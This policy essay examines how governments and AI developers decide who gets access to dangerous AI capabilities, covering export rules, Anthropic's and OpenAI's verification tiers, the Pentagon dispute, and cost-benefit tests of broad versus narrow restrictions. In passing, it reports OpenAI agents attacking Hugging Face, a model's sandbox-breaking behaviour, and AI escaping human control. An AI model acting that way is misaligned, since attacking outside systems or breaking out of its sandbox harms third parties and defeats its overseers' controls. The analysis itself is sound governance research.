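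Some security scholars would rather not rely on the threat of sabotage behind MAIM. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the country's AI ecosystem resilient enough to ride out an attack, as the superpowers did with their nuclear forces. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience works even against attackers nobody can identify, but it makes sabotage less effective, so a state cannot fully pursue both resilience and MAIM. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites MAIM as an example of the hype about military AI. If Lonergan is right, great powers have less reason to sabotage one another, but the case for keeping weapons from terrorists is unaffected.

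### What the law accepts as evidence of intent

Denial already has a legal basis in United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds every member state. The Council adopted it in April 2004, less than three months after Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology. Part of his network had operated legally. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for it, and Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export control law until 2010.

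The resolution forbids states to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain these weapons, and must control the relevant materials. A non-state actor is a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Governments must prohibit the weapons "in particular for terrorist purposes", but a terrorist motive is not necessary, so the prohibition would also cover someone who built a nerve agent weapon out of curiosity. The resolution identifies the materials and technology it covers largely by referring to treaties and national control lists, so whether it applies to an AI model depends mainly on whether governments list the model.

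Pariah states fall outside this definition because they are states. The Security Council instead restricts them by name, as it has North Korea since 2006. These restrictions depend on the great powers' interests. In March 2024 Russia, which had begun using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

Export law comes closer to judging intent. American end-use rules require a licence even for goods that aren't on any control list if the exporter knows that the buyer will use them for weapons of mass destruction. An exporter counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability of such use, and officials can infer that awareness if it deliberately ignored warning signs, such as a customer refusing to say what a product is for or ordering one that doesn't suit its business. In May 2025 BIS advised that these rules could apply to advanced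 chips if the customer would use them to train AI models for a weapons programme.

End-user rules apply to the buyer rather than to a particular sale. The best known is the American Entity List, which has a lower standard of evidence than a criminal conviction.

| Rule | Whom it restricts | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | Anyone acting without a state's lawful authority | An attempt to obtain a banned weapon; no terrorist motive needed |
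| American end-use rules | Any foreign buyer, for a particular transaction | The exporter knows of the weapons use or is aware of a high probability of it |
| European Union end-use rule | Any buyer outside the Union, for a particular transaction | Officials tell the exporter that the goods "are or may be intended" for such weapons, or the exporter knows they are |
| American Entity List | Named companies, institutes and people | Specific facts give officials reasonable cause to believe that the party is involved in activities against American interests, or may well become involved |

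A committee of officials from several departments can add a party to the Entity List by majority vote, but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. This makes sense if wrongly clearing a dangerous party is much worse than wrongly restricting a harmless one, but it also means one department can keep a harmless laboratory on the list.

Evidence of end use is much weaker for AI than for most goods. An inspector at a vaccine laboratory can see whether an imported fermenter is still there and what it is producing. If the laboratory imported chips, it could switch from training a drug discovery model to training a weapons model without moving any equipment. Its signed promise about end use would show, at most, what it intended when it bought the chips.

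### Judging actors by what they have done

Officials cannot observe intentions, so they often rely on conduct. They can ask whether an actor has kept its treaties, admitted inspectors, passed weapons to others or had serious accidents. Unlike nationality, conduct can be changed by the actor, so an excluded actor can become eligible again by behaving better.

BIS used inspections this way in February 2022, when it put two units of WuXi Biologics, a Chinese company that makes biological drugs and vaccine ingredients, on its Unverified List. It listed them because it had been unable to confirm how they used imported equipment, and it did not accuse them of anything. It removed both units by the end of the year, after officials completed their checks. The test of conduct wrongly denied a real vaccine manufacturer only temporarily, whereas a ban on Chinese companies would have continued to exclude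 it after the checks.

Refusing an inspection is grounds for suspicion but far from proof of a secret weapons programme. Suppose 5 percent of states have such a programme, and that half of them admit inspectors, as do 95 percent of the other states. About 34 percent of the states that refuse would then have a programme, compared with under 3 percent of those that agree.

Iraq is the most damaging example. It had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons by the early 1990s, but it obstructed inspectors for years, and Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe he might still have them. Iraq readmitted inspectors in late 2002, but by then the US government gave more weight to Iraq's record than to what the inspectors were finding. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

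A state can settle doubts through its conduct, as South Africa did. After it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it let inspectors examine the records of its abandoned bomb programme, and they found no sign that it had kept any weapons. But an excluded state has little reason to behave well without a credible promise of better treatment. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003, and the United States took it off its list of terrorism sponsors in 2006. Then in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea said publicly that disarming had left him defenceless.

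Past transfers are among the more useful evidence, because someone who has sold a weapon once has shown both the ability and the willingness to do it. But it can be hard to decide who was responsible. Pakistan's president pardoned the nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan the day after he confessed on television to transferring nuclear technology, and the government maintained that he had acted alone. Barring only Khan would ignore the possibility that others allowed the sales, while barring Pakistan would exclude many scientists who had nothing to do with them.

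AI developers have short track records. A company founded last year has no history, so a strict conduct test would favour established developers. An accident caused by an old model may be weak evidence about a new one. Counting reported incidents could also reward companies that hide them.

### Careless actors

An accident can kill as many people as an attack. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so a contagious pathogen could have killed far more.

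Careless actors may also be more numerous than hostile ones. If a cult has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and each of 20 well-meaning laboratories has a 0.1 percent chance, the laboratories together have about a 2 percent chance. A rule based only on intent would bar the cult but not the laboratories, which account for most of the risk.

Officials should still treat the two differently, barring hostile actors outright and careless ones only until they meet the standard. Better safety equipment would only help the cult survive long enough to attack, whereas training, inspections and liability can make the laboratories safer because they don't want an accident.

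Sometimes even that is too lenient. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a university laboratory. The disease had disappeared in nature, so most laboratories had little need for the virus, and any escape could have brought it back. By 1984 only two laboratories officially held it, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. A bad accident at one site had strengthened the case for excluding many others, including careful ones. That was acceptable because *D*, the harm from a false denial, was small, but *D* would be much larger for general-purpose AI.

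Carelessness also complicates the treatment of great powers. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of constraining great powers' intent, but a state that loses control of its AI endangers others even if its aims are peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja say that even a state's allies would have reason for grave concern if its AI systems began designing their successors with little supervision. In practice, then, states would threaten sabotage in response to conduct. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would lead states to cut corners on safety. OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, had no apparent hostile purpose. A rule that barred careless actors would have to cover leading American companies as well as foreign laboratories.

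### Who is rogue, and for how long

No treaty defines a rogue state. In 1994 Anthony Lake, President Clinton's national security adviser, named five "backlash states": Cuba, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya. He included Cuba, which had no significant nuclear programme, but not Pakistan, which was by then exporting centrifuge technology. The State Department replaced the term "rogue state" with "states of concern" in 2000, and the next administration brought back the old term.

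Official lists have the same problem. The United States removed North Korea from its list of terrorism sponsors in 2008 to keep disarmament talks going, and restored it in November 2017. North Korea tested five nuclear devices between those dates. Testing a bomb is not terrorism, so the list was never a good guide to nuclear danger. A supplier that used it to decide who may have a super weapon would have approved North Korea for nine years.

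The great powers could also apply the word to one another. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They respond that a bid for total dominance is what deserves that description, and that sabotage would be self-defence. In a real confrontation, each side could say the same about the other, and no court could compel either to accept a ruling. A definition based on specific acts, such as selling a banned weapon or expelling inspectors, would leave less room for such disputes. The states writing the definition may prefer a looser term because specific criteria would have to apply to them too.

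Judgements of intent can also become outdated. Iran was an American ally when it received its research reactor, and Bruce Ivins had worked on anthrax for the Army for about two decades before the letters the FBI blamed on him. An initial check would not have caught either problem. Suppliers can make access temporary and review it, but they have to notice that something has changed. If a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be the first to see a change in what a user asks for.

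## Developers who decide which users and governments get access

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its users and refuse them access. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began systematically restricting access to models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Each sells the public a version with safeguards and gives customers who pass a check access to more of the model's capabilities. The rules are mostly contract terms, which the companies can change without anyone else's approval.

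### How a user gets in

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the process in the most detail. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, each loosening the safeguards on the company's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models a little further.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
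| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks and the tools for them | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised practice attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank payments | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants must first prove who they are. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says both go to Persona, an outside firm. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work, and those who want to practise attacks must provide evidence of it. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services,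 two certified testers and proof of a recent job.

Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved bank still can't get help with risky biology. Every tier forbids extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. An approved organisation may work only on its own systems unless Anthropic separately approves a service for its clients.

Anthropic monitors customers once they have access. By default it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and people review requests that automated monitors flag. If an organisation on an upper tier exceeds its seat limit on the developer console, all its workspaces lose access until it complies. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but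 the published rules mention no appeal to anyone outside the company.

These checks vet employers more thoroughly than their employees. For the upper tiers, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it runs background checks, and the organisation can later add more members of its testing team without a new application. A reputable security firm could therefore give access to a dishonest employee. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked for the Army and would have looked like an ideal applicant. Monitoring is more likely than an entry check to catch someone like him, provided his requests look different from his colleagues'.

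Contractors are another weak point. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that a small group of people had gained access to its Mythos model through a third-party vendor. The company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that vendor. Mythos was then open to only a few dozen organisations, but each had its own suppliers, through which others might gain access.

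### From 50 partners to an application form

Anthropic itself chose who could use that early version, Claude Mythos Preview, and called the arrangement Project Glasswing. There was no application form. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

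Four of the 11 launch partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. They also run or supply much of the world's computing, so any sensible list of defenders would include them. But nobody outside Anthropic could check whether a less well-connected company had a better claim to a place.

The selection rule became clearer on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their code could do. In most cases, it estimated, an attack would affect more than 100 million people. The first group had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the programme had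 reached about one in a thousand of them. The others were false denials, because they would probably need the tools but had no access through the programme. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public and restricted versions of one model. In Fable, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests) flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests, which occurred in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards, but not the cyber ones, for a few biologists.

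The split bases the decision on the request instead of the person. A vaccine laboratory can use Fable for its accounts, its software and most of its writing without proving anything, and needs approval only for biology. An excluded laboratory therefore loses much less than if it were denied the model altogether, although it still loses the part it most wants. Anthropic admitted it had set the biology filter broadly so that it could release the model sooner.

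The company has since been narrowing the filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and about 40 percent fewer biology requests. Anthropic says, based on its own measurements, that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, it has reduced the rate of false denials without admitting additional dangerous users, which no rule based on nationality or ownership can do.

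Anthropic also offers some customers the model's output without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a finished result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask for an attack. Claude Enterprise customers can have their own code scanned this way even if they are outside the verification programme. Some risk remains, because a description of an unrepaired flaw would also interest an attacker, but it is far smaller than the risk of letting the same customer direct the model freely.

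### OpenAI's Daybreak and the Astra model

OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and offers general models with looser safeguards, while Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for cybersecurity. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be adults with a paid plan, to verify their identity and to protect their account with a physical security key. Organisations apply through an administrator, and governments have their own form.

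Approval for a tier does not unlock every model. The table shows the position at the end of November 2026, as OpenAI describes it.

| Customer | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Standard safeguards | No access |
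| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Only with a further approval |

Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and it started with the narrowest access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber functions. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and others responsible for critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name the organisations.

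OpenAI promised in its announcement that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Three months later, Blue customers got fewer refusals from Astra only if they worked within an organisation that had already passed the stricter Red review. Independent researchers were still waiting for the promised access because they can't apply for Red.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI reaches smaller defenders indirectly. It bars Daybreak customers from passing their access on to clients, but lets approved partners such as Accenture build the models into security services. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, such as water companies, local governments and community banks, starting in the United States.

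### What the published criteria leave open

Both companies publish what an applicant must submit, but not how they decide. OpenAI weighs identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion favours big, well-known defenders, and OpenAI doesn't say how much it counts. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

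In October 2026 the page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not qualify, including the legal environment it works in and the risk that somebody could divert the capability or a government could compel access to it. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. By December the page no longer carried the list, though Anthropic may still have been weighing those factors.

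The listed factors overlap with criteria that governments use. Anthropic has an ownership test for Chinese companies because it worries about compelled access, and the risk of diversion is a standard reason to refuse an export licence. A company in a country with intrusive security laws may therefore be refused access because of its location, even if its staff are honest, and never learn why.

Developers have some reasons for secrecy. If Anthropic published exactly which signs of bad faith its reviewers look for, dishonest applicants would avoid showing them, and thieves could use a public list of everyone with access to Mythos to find targets. These reasons don't apply to totals, so a company could publish how many applicants it refused, from which countries and on which broad grounds, without helping an attacker much. The public could then see whether the false denials fall mainly on one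 group.

### Governments inside and outside

Foreign governments have had very unequal access. Britain had the best access, because its AI Security Institute tests models for the developers. The institute published results for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. The European Union waited longer. On 2 June SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO had received access. Anthropic did not name the 15 or more countries in which its new partners were based, so an excluded government could not tell which of its neighbours had access.

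OpenAI briefed governments on its GPT-5.4-Cyber model before giving them access. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported in April that the company had described the model to American federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. About 50 federal cyber defence specialists saw a demonstration in Washington. Allies can learn from a briefing what to prepare for, but they still have to repair their software.

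China got neither, and its officials were reportedly worried about Mythos when they considered their own export limits. In Europe, the loudest complaints came after the June export order, which Washington at first eased only for American organisations.

A foreign institution may need approval from both an American company and the American government. Anthropic works with US officials to review every application for Specialized Access. Applicants have to show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain which tests the lower tier won't allow. A French grid operator could therefore have to tell a foreign government where it suspects its network is weak. France might reasonably prefer a less capable model that it could run domestically.

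### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has also refused a demand from its own government. It had supplied the Pentagon since July 2025 under a contract worth up to $200 million, and the military used Claude on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

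Dario Amodei gave different reasons for restricting surveillance and autonomous weapons. He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind, because agencies can lawfully buy scattered records about people, and AI can now assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He considered existing models too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. The Pentagon answered that it did not intend to use Claude for illegal surveillance or let weapons operate without human involvement, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations.

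The Pentagon set a deadline of 27 February. It threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for spying or sabotage, or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable, and he didn't give way. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth applied the supply-chain risk label, which the United States had never publicly applied to an American company before.

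Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, although it accepted the Pentagon's standard of lawful use. The military therefore still had a frontier model available despite Anthropic's refusal.

Anthropic sued in March, in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended Trump's order and one version of the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for speaking out. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. Civilian agencies could therefore keep using Claude while the Pentagon kept it out of military contracts. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government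 had acted legally.

The government and Anthropic kept working together elsewhere. PYMNTS reported in April that Anthropic had offered Mythos to organisations including parts of the government, and by the end of the year American officials were helping the company vet users for its top tier. The government, which had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, was also relying on it to protect the country's power grid.

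### Should companies decide?

The main argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they learn of a danger first. Fortune (2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic privately warned senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. No agency could have restricted the model before then, because none knew what it could do. Developers can also act within hours, and more precisely than the law usually does. A classifier can block one request and allow the next, whereas an export licence covers a whole model or a whole customer.

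Developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. If one security firm has Mythos and its competitor doesn't, the first may win customers for that reason alone. A developer may admit too many users because it needs revenue, or too few of its partners' rivals because it wants to please those partners.

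Nobody elected these companies, which was the Pentagon's main objection. It has some merit, since voters and their representatives are supposed to control the military in a democracy. But it applies less to limits on surveillance, because those limits protect the voters themselves. A company's refusal also doesn't amount to a veto as long as the government can buy from another supplier. If only one company had a capable model, its terms of service would in effect set military policy, and the objection would be much harder to answer.

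Companies also know little about the people they vet. Anthropic can see what a customer asks Claude, but not what the customer asks GPT-6, and it has no access to police or intelligence files. Someone whom one developer refuses can apply to the next. Suppose each developer wrongly admits a share *a* of dangerous applicants, and their mistakes are independent. Someone who applies to *n* of them gets in somewhere with probability

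1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

If each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an applicant, the chance that at least one does so is 19 percent with two developers and 41 percent with five. These figures assume that developers make mistakes independently. A good forgery would probably fool several reviewers, so the true figures should be lower, but they would still rise with every new company that offers such a model.

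### Sharing the decision

Most proposals for public control cover models rather than their users. Amodei's plan, for example, would let governments block models that fail an independent assessment. Such proposals leave open who may use a dangerous model that assessors have approved for only some people.

The United States already has public rules for who may handle dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register with the government before it may hold anthrax or Ebola, and the FBI checks each person who will handle them. The law lists who is ineligible, approval expires after at most three years, and anyone refused can ask for a review. A similar licence for AI would give a vaccine researcher who was refused access a reason and a way to appeal. It would not catch everyone, just as the pathogen rules did not stop Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist the FBI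 held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, from keeping his access to anthrax for years afterwards.

Such a scheme would also be slower than a company that aims to answer in two days, and a national agency would struggle to check foreigners. As a compromise, developers could keep deciding whom to admit but share the names of people they had removed for misuse, so that someone Anthropic had caught could not simply move to OpenAI. But a wrong entry on a shared list would shut a harmless applicant out of all five companies, whereas with separate reviews, someone refused by one company can usually get in at another. A shared list therefore needs an appeals process more than a private one does.

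The body that hears the appeal would have to be independent of both the government and the companies. An administration that labelled an American supplier a security risk during a contract dispute could also use a licensing office against a researcher who had criticised it, or against a laboratory in a country it was negotiating trade with.

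## Broad and narrow restrictions compared

An appeals body can correct wrong refusals one at a time, but the number of wrong refusals depends largely on how broad the rule is. Breadth includes both how many actors a rule covers and how many capabilities it denies them, so a rule can cover many actors but deny them few capabilities, or the reverse.

| | Few capabilities | Many capabilities |
|---|---|---|
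| Few actors | A developer stops one customer from using a model for cybersecurity | The American Entity List requires a licence to send named parties most American goods |
| Many actors | Scientists ask that nobody make mirror bacteria | The order of June 2026 bars every foreigner from everything two models can do |

The June 2026 order was too broad on both scales because it would have stopped a dentist in Toronto from using Claude Fable 5 to write letters.

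### A test for each denial

Restricting access is only one way to reduce misuse, but Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, expect it to become increasingly necessary for some capabilities as AI improves. Officials can test a particular denial by comparing the harm it prevents with the benefit it destroys. They should deny an actor a capability when

*p* · *r* · *H* > *B*,

where *p* is the chance that the actor would misuse the capability, *r* the share of that chance that denial removes, *H* the harm from misuse and *B* the benefit lost.

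Suppose officials think a vaccine laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing a pathogen model, and that misuse would do $100 billion of harm. If denying the laboratory access halves that chance, it prevents $5 million of expected harm. That justifies denial if the model is worth $2 million to the laboratory and its patients, but not if it is worth $20 million. If the laboratory can download a model that is nearly as good, denial may reduce the chance by only a twentieth, which prevents $500,000 of expected harm. Officials should then approve the application at either value.

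Debates about super weapons tend to focus on *H* and neglect *r*, which is often lowest for the most dangerous actors because they try hardest to get round a denial. An essay on the Azerbaijani news site Minval makes this point about nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their programmes because of the cost, while India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to build the bomb despite the non-proliferation regime.

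The test can also justify almost any denial if *H* is large enough. If misuse might kill a billion people, the expected harm seems to outweigh the needs of every hospital that applies, even when *p* is tiny. One safeguard is to apply the test to each capability separately. Denying only the dangerous function, as Anthropic's filters do, preserves most of *B*.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to use a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and five of them would misuse it. A broad rule excludes everyone from certain countries and everyone without an established employer. A narrow rule is based on a check of each applicant's identity, purpose and record, and excludes only some of the people the broad rule would.

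| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants denied | 600 | 30 |
| Misusers denied | 4 | 3 |
| Harmless applicants denied | 596 | 27 |
| Misusers admitted | 1 | 2 |

The broad rule stops one more misuser than the narrow rule but causes 569 more false denials. The rules treat everyone else the same way, so the choice between them depends only on these 570 people. On average, *p* for this group is 1 in 570. If denial removes all of the risk, the broad rule is better only when *H* is more than 570 times *B*. If access is worth $100,000 to each applicant, *H* must be more than $57 million. If the misuser could get equivalent help elsewhere three times out of four, *r* is 0.25 and the threshold rises to $228 million.

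A break-in at one company seldom does that much damage, so the narrow rule is usually better for a model that can do little more than help with one. A pandemic would do thousands of times as much damage, so the broad rule would be better for a model that could help start one, even though that rule wrongly refuses 569 more people.

The narrow rule needs more information. Checks at $5,000 per applicant would cost $5 million, less than a tenth of the $57 million in benefits the rule preserves. But a check finds nothing if the applicant has no record and lies well. If the checks caught only one of the five misusers, the broad rule would be much more attractive.

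### The case for having few holders

In practice, officials know neither how many misusers there are nor who they are, which is the main argument for breadth. If any holder of a super weapon might use it, there should be as few holders as possible. Suppose each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophic use in a given year. The chance that at least one of *n* holders does so is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

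With nine holders, the current number of nuclear-armed states, this is about 0.9 percent a year. With 100 holders, it is about 9.5 percent. Over 20 years, it rises to about 16 percent with nine holders and about 86 percent with 100.

The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and the historical record provides little evidence for or against it. States have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 country-years since the bombing of Nagasaki without using them in war. If the yearly risk per state were 0.1 percent, the chance of no use over those 500 country-years would be 61 percent. The chance would be 95 percent at a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, and 8 percent at a yearly risk of 0.5 percent.

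The holders' risks are also unlikely to be independent. If 100 holders all relied on the same AI model, and only a fault in that model could cause a catastrophe, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would stay at 0.1 percent, although that fault could cause 100 catastrophes at once. But nine holders form 36 pairs that could fight each other, and 100 form 4,950, so the risk of war could grow much faster than the number of holders, even if most pairs had nothing to fight about.

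The assumption of equal risk matters even more. Suppose five of the 100 holders each have a 2 percent yearly chance of catastrophic use, and the other 95 each have a 0.001 percent chance. The total is again a little under 10 percent. Excluding the five reduces it to about 0.1 percent, while excluding the other 95 would barely change it. A narrow rule is therefore far better if officials can identify the five, and a broad rule is useful mainly when they can't. Officials are more likely to identify a dangerous state than a dangerous cult, as Japan's failure to recognise Aum Shinrikyo in time suggests.

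### Lost defenders and new suppliers

A broad rule can be worse even if preventing attacks is the only aim. Among the 1,000 applicants, it leaves one misuser with access, and the narrow rule leaves two. But the narrow rule also admits 569 more harmless people, some of whom would find and repair flaws. If each defender reduced an attack's chance of success by 1 percent, 69 of them would halve it, and two misusers would succeed no more often than one would without them. The narrow rule would therefore lead to fewer successful attacks if more than about one in eight of the extra people worked on defence. The case for narrow rules is weaker in biology, where defences take longer to prepare.

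Defenders may also need the dangerous capability itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) proposes AI that learns what normal activity looks like, studies examples of attacks, and responds to anything suspicious. Those examples include malicious DNA designs, which someone has to supply and test. The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* warns that relying too heavily on non-proliferation would weaken American security, because hardening systems already in use is increasingly the important task.

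Exclusion also creates customers for rival suppliers. In the example, a company not bound by the rules could sell to 600 people under the broad rule, nearly all of them respectable. Under the narrow rule it could sell to only 30, a tenth of them misusers, and few investors would pay to develop a model for that market. Once the rival product exists, *r* falls for everyone, including the misusers the rule was meant to stop.

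After the June order, European lawmakers called for the EU to secure its own AI, which suggests that uncertainty can have the same effect. Lawfare argues that an arbitrary licensing process with unknown standards is unlikely to make AI reliably safer, and that licensing regimes may hurt American companies competing with China.

However, a rival needs production capacity as well as demand. American controls gave Huawei customers but limited what it could make for them. Huawei makes only a small fraction of the AI computing power that Nvidia does, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei could be making only about 1 percent as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. A supplier of AI models is harder to hold back in this way once enough chips are available.

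### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that somebody would attempt them. She doubts only that governments can indefinitely keep such AI from spreading, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

Her argument depends on the difference between tracking the most advanced AI at any given time and controlling a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The same distinction complicates compute thresholds. Stopping terrorists requires controlling a fixed level of capability, which gets harder every year as training costs fall.

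She imagines nuclear weapons requiring less uranium each year, at a lower level of enrichment. At first governments could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Toner would therefore treat the time between the first clear warning of a capability and its general availability as an "adaptation buffer". To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could help critical infrastructure operators improve their security, and software companies could build the best models' abilities into widely used defensive tools. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She is not an expert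 in either field and offers these as examples of the scale of effort required.

Earlier warnings and temporary restrictions both lengthen the buffer. If tests give six months' notice of a capability, and its developer then keeps it from spreading for another eight months, defenders have 14 months in all. Toner therefore supports limited restrictions, including keeping the newest models private while open equivalents catch up. She disagrees with advocates of non-proliferation less than the title of her piece suggests, because many of them, when pressed, also want only a delay of a year or two.

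*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case for reducing the harm from a given spread of a capability. It notes that restrictions become less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI, and that they block good uses along with bad ones. Successful preparation lowers *H*, so fewer denials pass the test.

A delay helps only if people use it to prepare. An official can impose a restriction by signing an order, but preparation depends on thousands of hospitals and water companies, many of which lack the money or staff. Toner herself thinks the strategy might fail if several threats arrived at once, or if someone found a way to greatly improve the hacking ability of models that had already spread. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

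### Weapons with no good defence

In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Felix Choussat disagrees with Toner about what defence can achieve, arguing that some weapons would be impossible or absurdly expensive to defend against. A defender has to protect everything, because an attacker can concentrate on the weakest point. Releasing two pathogens at once costs little more than releasing one, but a country that has prepared for one pandemic may be overwhelmed by two. Even a perfect missile interceptor would not stop a nuclear bomb in a shipping container.

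Defenses that work against one weapon may also fail against the next. Choussat accepts that DNA screening, wastewater monitoring and checks on customers might largely solve the problem of ordinary biological weapons, but mirror bacteria would still defeat plans that rely on monitoring outbreaks and treating patients with antibiotics. He therefore wants governments to restrict offensive capabilities before they become cheap, and believes that every actor who gets them early makes later enforcement more invasive and less effective. He expects the United States and China to have these capabilities first and hopes they will stop everyone else from acquiring them.

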